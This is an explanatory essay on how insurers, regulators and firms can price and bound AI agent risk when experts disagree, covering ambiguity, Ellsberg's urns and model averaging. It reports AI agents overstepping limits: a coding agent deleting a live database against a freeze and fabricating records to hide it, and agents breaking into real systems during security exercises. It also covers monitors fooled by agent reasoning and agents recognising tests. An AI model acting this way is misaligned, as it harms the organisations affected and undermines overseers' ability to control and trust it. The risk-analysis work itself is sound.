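# How to price and bound AI risks when nobody agrees on the model

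## What it means to price and bound a disputed risk

An AI agent is software that acts on someone's behalf, such as by editing a company's code, answering its customers or moving its money, often without a person approving each step. Pricing an agent's risk means working out what someone should be paid for carrying the losses it may cause. Bounding the risk means deciding which of the agent's actions, or which releases of it, to refuse. Insurers mostly do the pricing and regulators the bounding, while a company that runs agents has to do some of both. All of them would normally start from an estimate of how often the agent fails and how much a failure costs, but experts disagree on these estimates and have little past experience to settle the matter.

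Some of the losses have already happened. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on how to build an insurance market for agents, lists one caused by Replit's coding agent. Although its users had told it to freeze all changes, the agent deleted a live database and then fabricated about 4,000 records that hid the deletion. Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, reported that insurers who had spent years defining what counts as a hack were now adapting their cover to agents. A policy written for outside intruders may not clearly cover a deletion by a company's own agent.

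### Two jobs

Pricing a risk means assigning it an amount of money. When bounding a risk, the decision maker chooses yes or no, and refuses if the probability or size of harm is above an upper limit, called the bound.

Disagreement among experts affects pricing and bounding differently. A fair price moves with every change in the estimated probability, so an insurer whose advisers put the yearly chance of failure at 0.1% and at 1% must set a price despite a tenfold gap between the estimates. A regulator who refuses anything above 5% can ignore that disagreement because both estimates are below the limit. Mistakes also have different consequences. An insurer who charges too little on one policy can often make up the loss on others, whereas a regulator who wrongly permits a release may allow harm that no payment can reverse.

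Pricing a risk and bounding it become the same thing at the extreme, since a price that nobody will pay works as a refusal. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) examines what would happen if one widely used AI system failed and every insured business that relied on it suffered losses at once. Providers' incident histories allow a partial estimate of the probability, though the data are sparse. Insurance fails in that analysis because the losses arrive together, and a premium large enough to cover the worst joint loss would exceed what buyers would plausibly pay. Disputed probabilities are therefore only one obstacle to insuring agents, though they remain even when firms' losses are independent.

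### Expected loss and the worked case

Pricing and bounding a risk both usually start from the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of losing $100m has an expected loss of $1m. If losses of several sizes are possible, the expected loss is the sum of each size multiplied by its probability. Estimating these probabilities and sizes for an AI agent is itself a research problem. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that earlier legal proposals for insuring agents left the estimate of losses outside the contract. It tries to derive that estimate from the agent's observed behaviour, the setting it works in and the customer's exposure.

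The following worked case is invented. Its numbers make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of any real agent's failure rate.

Suppose a firm employs people to review its AI agent's actions before they take effect. Stopping the reviews for a year would save $3m, but the agent might then cause one severe failure that year, costing $100m. With review, we assume no such failure can happen. The firm has three models of the danger, where a model is an account of how often and how badly an agent fails, not the AI itself. The firm gives each model a weight based on how credible it finds that model, and the weights add up to 1.

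| Model | Yearly probability of severe failure | Weight | Expected loss | Saving minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 0.6 | $0.1m | +$2.9m |
| Middle | 1% | 0.3 | $1m | +$2m |
| High | 10% | 0.1 | $10m | −$7m |

The saving equals the expected loss when the probability is 3%. Low and Middle are below that point, so a firm that believed either model would stop the reviews. A firm that believed High, which is well above it, would keep them.

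### Risk and ambiguity

Suppose a single insurer covers 1,000 firms in this position, and their agents fail independently of one another. If everybody accepted Middle, the insurer would expect about 10 severe failures in the year, and in most years the count would fall between 4 and 16. This is risk, because the insurer knows the probabilities but not the outcome. Covering more firms makes the total more predictable relative to its size, which is much of why insurance works.

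Under Low, the insurer should expect about 1 failure, and under High, about 100. Insuring more firms would make each forecast more precise, but it would not close the gap between them. This uncertainty about which probabilities are right is called ambiguity.

Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, a survey of decision theory, separates the same two layers: chance within a model, and uncertainty across models. The procedure that follows has two steps. One first judges each action under every model in turn, as the last column of the table does, and then combines the verdicts. (There is a further worry, that every model on the list is wrong, which Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, treat as separate from ambiguity.)

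On one respected view, the weights make the second step trivial. If the firm gives High a weight of 0.1, it can multiply and add to get a single probability, and then it faces an ordinary risk. The economist Frank Knight had argued in 1921 that some uncertainties cannot be measured. Frank Ramsey and later the statistician Leonard Savage answered that a person's bets reveal a probability for any event, provided the bets are consistent with one another. Savage wrote axioms defining consistency and proved that anyone who obeys them acts as if every uncertainty had a probability.

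### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described two situations in which sensible people would not obey Savage's axioms and, on reflection, would not want to.

One experiment uses two urns, each with 100 balls. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Within either urn, most people do not mind which colour they bet on. But when asked which urn they would rather use to bet on red, most choose the 50:50 urn, and most choose it again when asked about black.

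No single probability is consistent with these answers. If *p* is the person's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn, the preference about red implies that *p* is less than one half. The preference about black implies that 1 − *p*, the probability of drawing black from that urn, is also less than one half, so *p* would have to be more than one half as well.

Ellsberg's better-known example uses a single urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other sixty are black and yellow, in unknown proportion. There are four bets:

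| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (unknown) | Yellow (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People often prefer I to II and IV to III. If *r*, *b* and *y* are the probabilities of the three colours, preferring I to II requires *r* > *b*, and preferring IV to III requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, which simplifies to *b* > *r*. These requirements contradict each other however much a person enjoys money or dislikes gambling, because every bet has the same two prizes.

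The axiom at fault is Savage's sure-thing principle. Bets I and II pay the same amount if the ball is yellow, and so do III and IV. The only difference between the two pairs is that the yellow payment rises from $0 to $100 for both bets. Under this principle, a change common to both options should not reverse the choice between them. But the change does affect what the person knows about the chance of winning. That chance is exactly one third with bet I and two thirds with bet IV, while with II and III it could lie anywhere in a wide range.

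Ellsberg put these thought experiments to people he knew, many of them leading theorists, rather than running a laboratory study. He did cite an almost identical experiment by John Chipman with similar results. Some respondents, including the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others, including Savage, broke them and stood by their choices after thinking it over. Many still chose the urn with known contents when it held 49 winning balls instead of 50, and they would pay less for a draw from the unknown urn even after seeing a small, evenly split sample from it.

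Ellsberg anticipated the objection that such people count the worst possibilities twice, since their best estimate already gives the bad cases their proper weight. His imagined respondent answers that the best estimate rests on very little evidence. It is good enough for bets in pennies, but when the stakes are serious, one also wants to know how much one might reasonably expect to lose if the estimate is badly off. On this account, the respondent acts as if the worst were somewhat more likely than the best estimate implies, but does not expect it to happen.

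The strength of the reply depends on where the weights come from. If the firm in the worked case had drawn its 0.1 for High from a long record of similar models, most of which had turned out to be too gloomy, then counting High again would clearly be a mistake. If somebody just wrote down 0.1 in a meeting, the complaint is much weaker. Ellsberg claimed only that nobody had shown the cautious choice to be foolish, not that it was correct. He also noticed a drawback of this sort of rule, which is that it favours familiar arrangements over new ones, when people may be deceiving themselves in thinking they understand the familiar ones.

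### Vague experts and quarrelling experts

Ellsberg defined ambiguity as a quality of a person's information that depends on its "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity'". This definition applies to disputes among specialists as well as to draws from an urn of unknown contents. A person can have plenty of information and still face a great deal of ambiguity if the people who supply it contradict one another.

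*Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs* (Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker, 2012) distinguishes imprecision from conflict. Under imprecision, two experts agree on a range, such as a probability between 0% and 20%. Under conflict, they give different exact figures, such as 0% and 20%. Both cases have the same end points and the same midpoint, 10%.

Baillon and colleagues asked 61 engineering students in Paris to consider a hypothetical risk of losing €1,000 and found the certain loss that each student considered equally bad. When experts agreed that the probability was 10%, the average was €146, already above the expected loss of €100. It rose to €221 when the experts were imprecise and fell to €102 when they conflicted. The researchers suggest that it fell because people give extra weight to an expert who is certain, and in this case the certain expert had ruled the loss out. In a second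 experiment, students in Rotterdam again treated an imprecise 10% as worse than a known 10%, roughly as if it were 16%, but conflict between experts no longer made the risk seem less bad.

Other studies suggest that people dislike conflicting information. Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, found that people generally prefer two vague sources that agree to two precise ones that contradict each other, and regard the contradictory sources as less credible. But preferences split almost evenly when the outcome was bad, and insurance covers bad outcomes. The way the choice is presented also matters. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* found that participants treated conflict and vagueness alike when comparing each with a small certain sum, but overwhelmingly avoided conflict when choosing between the two. These results are too mixed to assume that an underwriter's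 instinct about disagreeing experts reliably raises or lowers the price. Even the aversion to ambiguity in Ellsberg's examples, which concern prizes, may not carry over to losses, since Baillon and colleagues note that most experiments with losses have found people seeking ambiguity.

The distinction between conflict and imprecision affects the arithmetic, whatever people's instincts are. The worked case is a conflict, with three exact figures and a weight on each. Suppose an adviser reports it to the board as imprecision, "somewhere between 0.1% and 10%", and the board takes the midpoint. That is 5.05%, an expected loss of $5.05m, and the reviews continue. This calculation leaves out the weights, and so ignores the firm's opinion that High is the least credible of the three.

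### How the rule settles the decision

Once the weights are restored, the firm still needs a rule for combining the models. There are three main families of rules. Model averaging treats the weighted average of the models' probabilities as the agreed probability. A worst-case rule judges each option by the model under which it does worst. The third family falls between these two, keeping the weights but giving extra weight to models under which an option does badly.

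Averaging gives an expected loss of $1.36m, less than half of the saving, so the firm stops the reviews. Under the worst-case rule, the expected loss is $10m, so the firm keeps them. Under an intermediate rule, the decision depends on how much extra weight the rule gives High. If Low and Middle keep their proportions to each other, the firm keeps the reviews once High's weight rises from 10% to about 27%.

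An insurer asked to cover the same failure would start from a price of $1.36m if it averaged the models and $10m if it used the worst case, before any allowance for expenses or capital. Suppose a regulator forbids unreviewed operation wherever the yearly chance of a severe failure exceeds 3%. The regulator would permit unreviewed operation based on the average of 1.36% but forbid it based on the worst model's 10%.

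## Listing the rival models of how AI agents fail

The firm in the worked case was given three models, but a real firm has to write its own list, which decision theorists call an ambiguity set. No rule for combining models can make up for a model missing from the list. A model belongs on the list if an informed person who had seen the evidence could reasonably believe it, and if it gives a probability for each size of loss. A judgment like "the agent is probably fine" does not qualify because it doesn't give those probabilities.

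### Breaking a failure into steps

Nobody has a long record of $100m agent failures, but a firm may know something about the steps that lead to one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often a dangerous sequence of events begins, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm if it does.

In a hypothetical example, the firm's agent sometimes gets a task that it cannot finish within its permissions. It may then exceed them, a monitoring program may miss this, and the action may affect something worth $100m.

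| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks per year | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that the agent oversteps | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that the monitor misses it | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that it then costs $100m | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Severe failures per year | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The totals for Low and High differ a hundredfold, but each model differs from Middle in only one step. Compared with someone who believes Middle, someone who believes Low trusts the monitor more, and someone who believes High trusts the agent less. The firm can investigate the monitor and the agent separately, which it could not do if it had only the totals.

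The full method of Murray and colleagues has six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, split each into measurable parts, and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick indicators, such as scores on a standard test of ability, and ask experts how far those indicators should shift each part. Finally, they run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and tallies the results. This produces statements such as "a 5% chance of more than $1bn in damage a year". Murray and colleagues have mostly applied the method to criminals who use AI for cyberattacks, and they acknowledge that data on realised harm are too scarce to check such estimates properly.

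Much published work stops well short of listing rival models of how AI agents fail. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, complain that developers mostly measure what their systems can do. A capability score is an input to a risk estimate, but it leaves out who uses the system, what it can access and what safeguards constrain it.

The simulation pools the experts' answers into one distribution, so it averages the rival models before anybody chooses a rule. A firm that wants to keep the disagreement visible should run the simulation separately for each expert, or for each group of experts who think alike.

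### Counting incidents

The first place to look for the missing numbers is the record of what agents have done. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI systems, described four incidents in which its agents broke into real organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises in which the agent had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. The agent was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

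In the worst incident, an agent called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the agent used to enter a security company's database. Another agent, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An unreleased research system broke into outside accounts and stopped when it worked out that they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command to stop did not work. After further attempts to give up, it broke into a stranger's machine.

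Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs in which an agent might have reached the internet and found three such incidents, or one in 47,000 runs. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of all kinds and found four, or one in 120 million. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in July 2026, during an exercise that deliberately gave agents internet access. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 to Mythos 5, or 21% of that model's 43 runs.

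The rates of one in 120 million and one in five can both be correct because they were measured under different conditions. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the agent had no occasion to attack anyone. In the AISI runs, it had a hard task, an open connection and none of the usual safeguards against hacking. The firm's table separates how often an agent has the chance to overstep from how often it does so when it has the chance. The 21% is evidence about the second of these, but not about how often the chance arises in office work.

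An incident record is good evidence that a failure can happen but much weaker evidence that one is rare, because it contains only what somebody noticed. For example, Anthropic did not find the January 2026 Opus 4.6 incident until August.

The explanation of an incident can also change. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the agents had written in their reasoning that the targets were part of a simulation. If that was right, a firm could remove most of the danger by fixing its network settings. By September Anthropic had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the agents wrote. Its researchers had replayed the Mythos 5 transcript with added signs that the targets were real, and the agent mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that the agent tends to explain away evidence that gets in the way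 of its task, and it might do that in other jobs too.

### Two readers of the same tests

Anthropic then rebuilt the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. AISI built its own simulation of 100 scenarios. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none.

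Someone who trusts tests will find this reassuring. Mythos 5 was an outlier, and its successors do better. A likely contributing cause is that Anthropic left out of its training some exercises that reward an agent for accepting failure, which Anthropic now considers a mistake. The safeguards on Anthropic's released products would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. If this reader takes AISI's 0.3% as the chance that the agent oversteps and keeps the rest of the Middle column, the result is 0.0006 severe failures a year, or 0.06%.

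A reader who distrusts tests will start with Anthropic's admission that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Its testers had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and had no permitted solution. The two simulations also give rates for Mythos 5.1 that differ by a factor of a hundred. Part of that gap arises because Anthropic counted more kinds of harmful act and used an automated tester that provokes them, so the rate depends heavily on who designs the test. This reader would rather use the 21% from the live internet, and would want proof that newer agents are better before lowering it. With that rate, the Middle column gives 0.042 failures a year, or about 4%.

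The firm breaks even at 3%, so the first reader would stop the reviews and the second would keep them, even though both have read the same documents. Unless the firm can show that one of them is being unreasonable, both models belong on the list.

Both readers also assume that the steps are independent, but the incidents undermine this assumption. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring programs over the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning and about 50% when it could not, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. The same argument that led the agent to overstep also kept the monitor from flagging it. If that always happened, Middle's 10% chance of a miss would become 100%, and its total would rise from 0.01 failures a year to 0.1, which matches High even though nobody's opinion of the agent has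 changed.

### Agents that recognise a test

Even a perfectly realistic test needs many runs to provide useful evidence about rare failures. If an agent fails in 1% of runs, there is a 5% chance that it will get through 300 runs without failing. If it fails in 0.1% of runs, it has the same chance of getting through 3,000.

More runs do not help if the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be facing a test of its conduct. Newer Anthropic agents mentioned this much more often and attacked far less. The researchers could not tell whether the newer agents had become better behaved or better at spotting tests.

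Suppose an agent never misbehaves in a test that it recognises. Its failure rate in testing is then its real failure rate multiplied by the share of tests it does not recognise. An agent with a real failure rate of 10% that recognises 97% of tests will fail 0.3% of them, and so will an agent with a real failure rate of 0.3% that recognises none. Running the test a million times would measure the 0.3% precisely but would not show which of the two agents was being tested.

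A low rate may also reflect lack of skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered no malicious code in AISI's scenarios, but when it gave up, it mostly cited practical obstacles instead of the harm it might do. An equally willing but more capable agent would get further.

Tests can exaggerate the danger too. An agent that correctly concludes it is in a simulation may do things it would not do to real people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's runs, but it stated in 89% of them that the results it was getting were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated when they were real. That seems right, but it means a failure rate from testing is neither a reliable minimum nor a reliable maximum.

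### Asking experts

When tests and records are not enough, we have to ask people for their judgement. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025. Of the 272 AI experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed all three rounds.

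The study divided AI risks into 24 domains, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each domain they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100bn in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 domains at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments took no new precautions. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five stayed above 10% and every domain stayed at 5% or more. These figures cannot simply be added. Catastrophes in different domains are probably correlated, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one would happen.

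Other groups give very different numbers. Saeri and colleagues cite much lower forecasts from tournaments, in which people compete to predict events. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group were domain experts, and the sceptical group were mainly "superforecasters", who have a strong record on short-range questions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey, AI researchers answered questions about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports their answers.

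| Who answered | Event caused by AI | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel, highest-rated domain | More than 1 million deaths, $100bn lost or similar | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Tournament forecasters | A stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths | 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |
| AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| Concerned experts | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
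| Sceptics | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |

Some of the spread comes from differences in definition. The top two rows do not really contradict each other, because a loss of $100bn is far easier to reach than 800 million deaths. In the bottom two rows, both groups answered the same question and their answers differ by a factor of more than 160, so those estimates do conflict.

In Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so track records do not show whom to believe. Skill at such questions also may not carry over to rare disasters. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than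 superforecasters do. These concerns justify giving the Delphi figures less weight, but hardly justify dividing them by a hundred.

Averages hide how experts are divided, which matters most when listing rival models, so it is better to keep each cluster of opinion as a separate model. A panel mean of 20% could come from everyone saying 20%, or from a fifth being certain of disaster and the rest ruling it out. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale. The AI researchers' mean was three times their median, which suggests that a minority gave very high answers.

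The firm also cannot use these percentages for its own case, because they concern harm to the world over years or decades, and a $100m loss is only at the border between "substantial" and "severe" on the Delphi scale. But it can use the same method and ask its experts about each row of its table.

### Failures nobody has thought of

Experts can only put a probability on a failure that someone has described. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) begins with the failures that nobody has described. It divides possible catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but that have not occurred, and those that have occurred. An analyst who works only from past losses in effect gives the first two groups a probability of zero.

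Their remedy is a repeated exchange between two teams. Scenario writers describe a catastrophe in detail, including its causes and what might have stopped it. Insurance underwriters then estimate its likelihood and cost, and decision makers combine the estimates. Each round identifies some events that had not been imagined before.

American insurers already do something like this for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The bomb scatters 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium in a wind of 5 to 10 miles per hour from the southwest. Because the scenario gives a location and a wind direction, an insurer can look up which of its customers are in the path of the caesium.

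Carpenter and colleagues build their mathematics on a standard insurance formula, in which the total loss up to time *t* is

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Here *N*(*t*) is the random number of events so far and *Z*ᵢ is the cost of each one. The average yearly loss is the yearly rate of events multiplied by their average cost. Suppose the firm's agents have caused a $5m loss about once every ten years, which averages $0.5m a year. A scenario writer then describes a $100m failure that has never happened, and the underwriters judge it a once-in-200-years event. That adds another $0.5m a year, which doubles the estimate.

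Carpenter and colleagues' analysis supports keeping the two teams independent. A writer who had to defend a probability would drop any scenario that might look silly, and an underwriter who had helped write a vivid story might come to find it likely. The separation can also lower estimates, because writing down a vague fear sometimes shows that it depends on a long chain of unlikely steps.

Anthropic's testers seem not to have imagined the 2026 incidents before they happened. The company has since added to its routine tests exercises with no permitted solution and ordinary software tasks that an agent can finish only by breaking out of its confined environment. But no team can tell how much it has still not imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process leaves some of this ambiguity. A firm could add an allowance for unlisted events and reduce it as scenarios come to cover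 some of them, though the size of the allowance would be a guess.

### How much detail a decision needs

A list of models could grow forever, so the firm needs some way of knowing when to stop. The engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell offered one in *Uncertainties in Risk Analysis* (1996), which sets out six levels of treating uncertainty. Applied to the worked case, they look like this:

| Level | What the analyst works out | For the firm |
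|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whether a hazard exists | An unreviewed agent could fail severely |
| 1 | The worst possible loss | $100m |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | A 10% chance of losing $100m |
| 3 | A best estimate | 0.1%, from the most credible model |
| 4 | One probability distribution | 1.36%, after averaging |
| 5 | A distribution for each rival model | 0.1%, 1% and 10% |

Each level takes more work than the one before, and the extra work is wasted if a lower level already settles the decision. If reviewing the agent's actions cost nothing, level 0 would be enough to justify it. If ending the reviews saved $12m, a firm that cared only about expected loss could stop at level 2, because the expected loss is only $10m even at the upper bound. At the actual saving of $3m, the right choice depends on the model, so the firm needs level 5, a full ambiguity set.

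### How lists go wrong

Listing near-duplicate models is the easiest error to miss. Suppose the firm gives every model on its list equal weight. Low, Middle and High then average 3.7%, which is above 3%, so the reviews continue. If a consultant adds two slightly different versions of Low, both close to 0.1%, the average falls to about 2.3% and the reviews stop, although nobody has learned anything about the agent. Two experts who rely on the same test results are duplicates in much the same way. The firm can avoid this problem by grouping models that rest on the same evidence and dividing the weight first among the groups and then within them. Duplicates don't affect the worst-case rule, because copies of Low don't change which model is worst.

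That rule is much more vulnerable to a missing pessimistic model. If nobody had thought of High, and Low and Middle kept their relative weights, the average would be 0.4% and the worst case 1%. Both rules would tell the firm to stop the reviews, and their agreement would look like strong support. Such gaps are probably common. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. The stakes determine how unlikely a model can be and still belong on the list, but the list should at least include the view of the best-informed person who would object to the decision.

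Whoever draws up the list may gain from what is on it. The agent's vendor would like High left off, and an insurer arguing for a larger premium would like it kept. Outside review helps only if the reviewer is free to disagree in public. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assesses part of Anthropic's August 2026 report. The reviewers worked only from that report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A veto still makes published reviews less informative, because readers would never see a review that the company had blocked. A firm that has to rely on its vendor's list can ask someone with the opposite interest to add to it, and can keep a record of every model the firm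 rejects and why.

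## Averaging the models

Once the firm has its list, the simplest rule to apply is model averaging. If model *k* gives a severe failure the probability *p*ₖ and has weight *w*ₖ, the average is

$$p = \sum_{k} w_k\,p_k$$

In the worked case, the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.36%, which led the firm to stop the reviews.

High has only a tenth of the weight but contributes $1m of the $1.36m expected loss, or 74%, so this rule does not ignore a pessimistic minority. Middle contributes $0.3m and Low $0.06m. Even if Low's probability were zero, the average probability would only fall to 1.30%. The firm should therefore focus on how much weight High deserves and whether its 10% probability is right, and need not worry much about whether Low is too optimistic.

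### Where the weights come from

In Bayesian model averaging, the firm starts with prior weights, which express its judgement before seeing some body of data, and revises them according to how well each model predicted the data. If *D* is the data and πₖ is the prior weight of model *M*ₖ, the new weight is

$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k\,P(D\mid M_k)}{\sum_i \pi_i\,P(D\mid M_i)}$$

Here *P*(*D* | *M*ₖ) is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.

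Suppose the firm stops the reviews and has a severe failure within a year. High gave this a probability of 10%, Middle 1% and Low 0.1%. Starting from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weights become 4% for Low, 22% for Middle and 74% for High. The average rises to 7.6%, and the firm brings the reviews back. (High's new weight matches its old share of the expected loss because both come from dividing 0.1 × 10% by 1.36%.)

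A year without a failure changes much less. High's weight falls from 10% to 9.1%, and the average falls to 1.27%. After ten such years, High would still have a weight of 3.9%. Low and Middle are even harder to separate, since it would take about 77 years without a failure to double the odds of Low against Middle. No firm will run the same agent for that long, so when failures are rare, the weights stay close to their starting values. *Bayesian model averaging* (2015), a systematic review of the method, calls the choice of prior weights "non trivial" in most applications. An insurer could learn faster by pooling the records of many firms, but only if their agents were comparable and did not all fail for the same reason.

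Plentiful data can cause the opposite problem. As data accumulate, the weight of one model tends towards 1 and the others tend towards zero, as *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains. This is desirable if one of the models is true. But if they are all wrong, the weights concentrate too readily on a single model, even when several predict about equally well, according to research that *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) cites. This could happen to a firm that fits its models to small failures, which are common. A few thousand coding errors might give nearly all the weight to the model that predicts coding errors best, though it may be no better than the others at predicting a $100m loss.

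### Arithmetic or geometric

The formula above is an arithmetic average. A geometric average multiplies the probabilities together, after raising each to the power of its weight. The firm does the same for the probabilities of no failure and rescales the two results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_{\text{geo}} = \frac{\prod_k p_k^{\,w_k}}{\prod_k p_k^{\,w_k} + \prod_k (1-p_k)^{\,w_k}}$$

Geometric averaging gives about 0.32%, less than a quarter of the arithmetic figure, from the same models and weights. The firm would stop the reviews under either average. For the firm to keep them, High's weight would have to reach about 68% with geometric averaging, but only about 27% with arithmetic averaging.

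One advantage of the geometric average is that, if the experts' weights stay fixed and they all learn the same new fact, they can update their probabilities before or after pooling and get the same result. The order does matter for an arithmetic average with fixed weights, but Bayesian model averaging avoids that problem by updating the weights too.

Which average is right depends on what the weights mean. If a weight of 0.1 means a 10% chance that High is correct, the laws of probability require the arithmetic average. If the weights only measure how much the firm respects each expert, they don't determine which average to use. The geometric average is also worrying in safety work, because one expert who puts the probability at exactly zero makes the pooled probability zero, however little weight that expert has. For this reason, the arithmetic average seems the better default.

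The average is also fairly stable when models are added. If the firm added a fourth model with a 50% chance of failure and a weight of 1%, the average would rise from 1.36% to about 1.85%, while the worst case would jump from 10% to 50%. *Robust risk measures* (Righi and Targino, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a numerical study of uncertain payoffs. As the range of possibilities widened, the worst-case measure of risk grew in proportion to the range, while the paper's averaged measure grew more slowly.

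### The argument from consistency

The theoretical case for averaging starts from Savage's axioms. Anyone who obeys them acts on a single probability, and if the firm's weights are its real degrees of belief in the models, that probability must be the weighted arithmetic average of the models' probabilities. Ellsberg's respondents were willing to give up one of these axioms, the sure-thing principle. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008; published in 2009 as *The ambiguity aversion literature*) argues that giving it up has much worse consequences than Ellsberg's examples suggest, because they involve only one decision.

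Their examples use an urn like Ellsberg's, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, and add a second decision. A gambler who judges every bet by its worst case at first prefers a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow, as Ellsberg's respondents did.

Suppose someone draws the ball and reveals whether it is yellow before the gambler has to choose between red and black. If it is yellow, the gambler wins either way. If it isn't, it came from 30 red balls and anywhere from 0 to 60 black ones, so the chance of red is at least a third and the chance of black could be zero. The gambler switches to red, and so ends up with the bet that looked worse at the start.

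A gambler who doesn't foresee the switch might pay a small fee to bet on black or yellow, then end up with the bet on red or yellow, which was available for free. A gambler who does foresee it would pay not to be told whether the ball is yellow. Similarly, a firm might turn down a free test of its agent because it expects to react badly to the result. Someone who averages never has a reason to avoid free information, because they can always ignore it.

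The gambler could instead stick to the original plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that money already spent would then affect the decision. Suppose the gambler can pay $30 in advance to raise the prize for a yellow ball from $0 to $100. Judged by the worst case, the gambler should pay and plan to bet on black, which guarantees an expected $37 after the fee, compared with $33 from not paying and betting on red. If the ball then turns out not to be yellow, sticking to the plan means that a gambler who paid must bet on black and one who didn't must bet on red. Yet both face the same choice with the same information, and the $30 can't be recovered. One proposed fix is to discard any beliefs that would upset the plan. Here, a gambler who paid would have to assume that the urn contains at least 15 black balls, even though paying gives no evidence about the urn's contents.

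Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people make Ellsberg's choices out of habit. In ordinary life, whoever offers a bet may have rigged the odds, and people stay suspicious even in experiments where nobody can rig them. This explanation leaves room for caution about AI agents, because a vendor that chooses which test results to publish is much more like the person who might have rigged the bet than like a neutral urn.

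### Replies to the consistency argument

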